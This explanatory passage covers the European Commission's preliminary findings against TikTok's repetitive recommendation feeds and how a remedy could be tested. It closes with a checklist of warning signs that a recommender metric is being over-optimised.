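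The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, and make its controls easier to find. It considers the existing "not interested" button ineffective. TikTok says the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate", and it can respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it up to 6% of its annual revenue (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The findings were still preliminary on 16 November, when *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) called for binding rules on safer design.

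The harm the Commission describes comes from repetition, so checking videos one at a time could miss it. Someone may find one video about loneliness comforting but may feel worse after forty in a row. A useful test of any remedy would measure how often people see long runs of such videos and compare the result with a limit set in advance. It should also check for side effects. For example, ranking by stated preferences on Twitter made feeds less angry but removed many posts from the other side of politics.

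### Signs of over-optimisation

A team should investigate before optimising further if it sees any of these signs:

- The metric keeps rising while satisfaction, complaints or another outcome outside it gets worse.
- People who look at the highest-scoring results don't think they are the best ones.
- A small group of users, or one term in the formula, accounts for most of the gain.
- The gain shrinks or reverses as the test continues.
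- Early measures improve, but the later outcomes they used to predict don't.
- Each result scores well, but results for different people or repeated requests become more alike.
- More people switch off recommendations, hide items or say they regret the time they spent.
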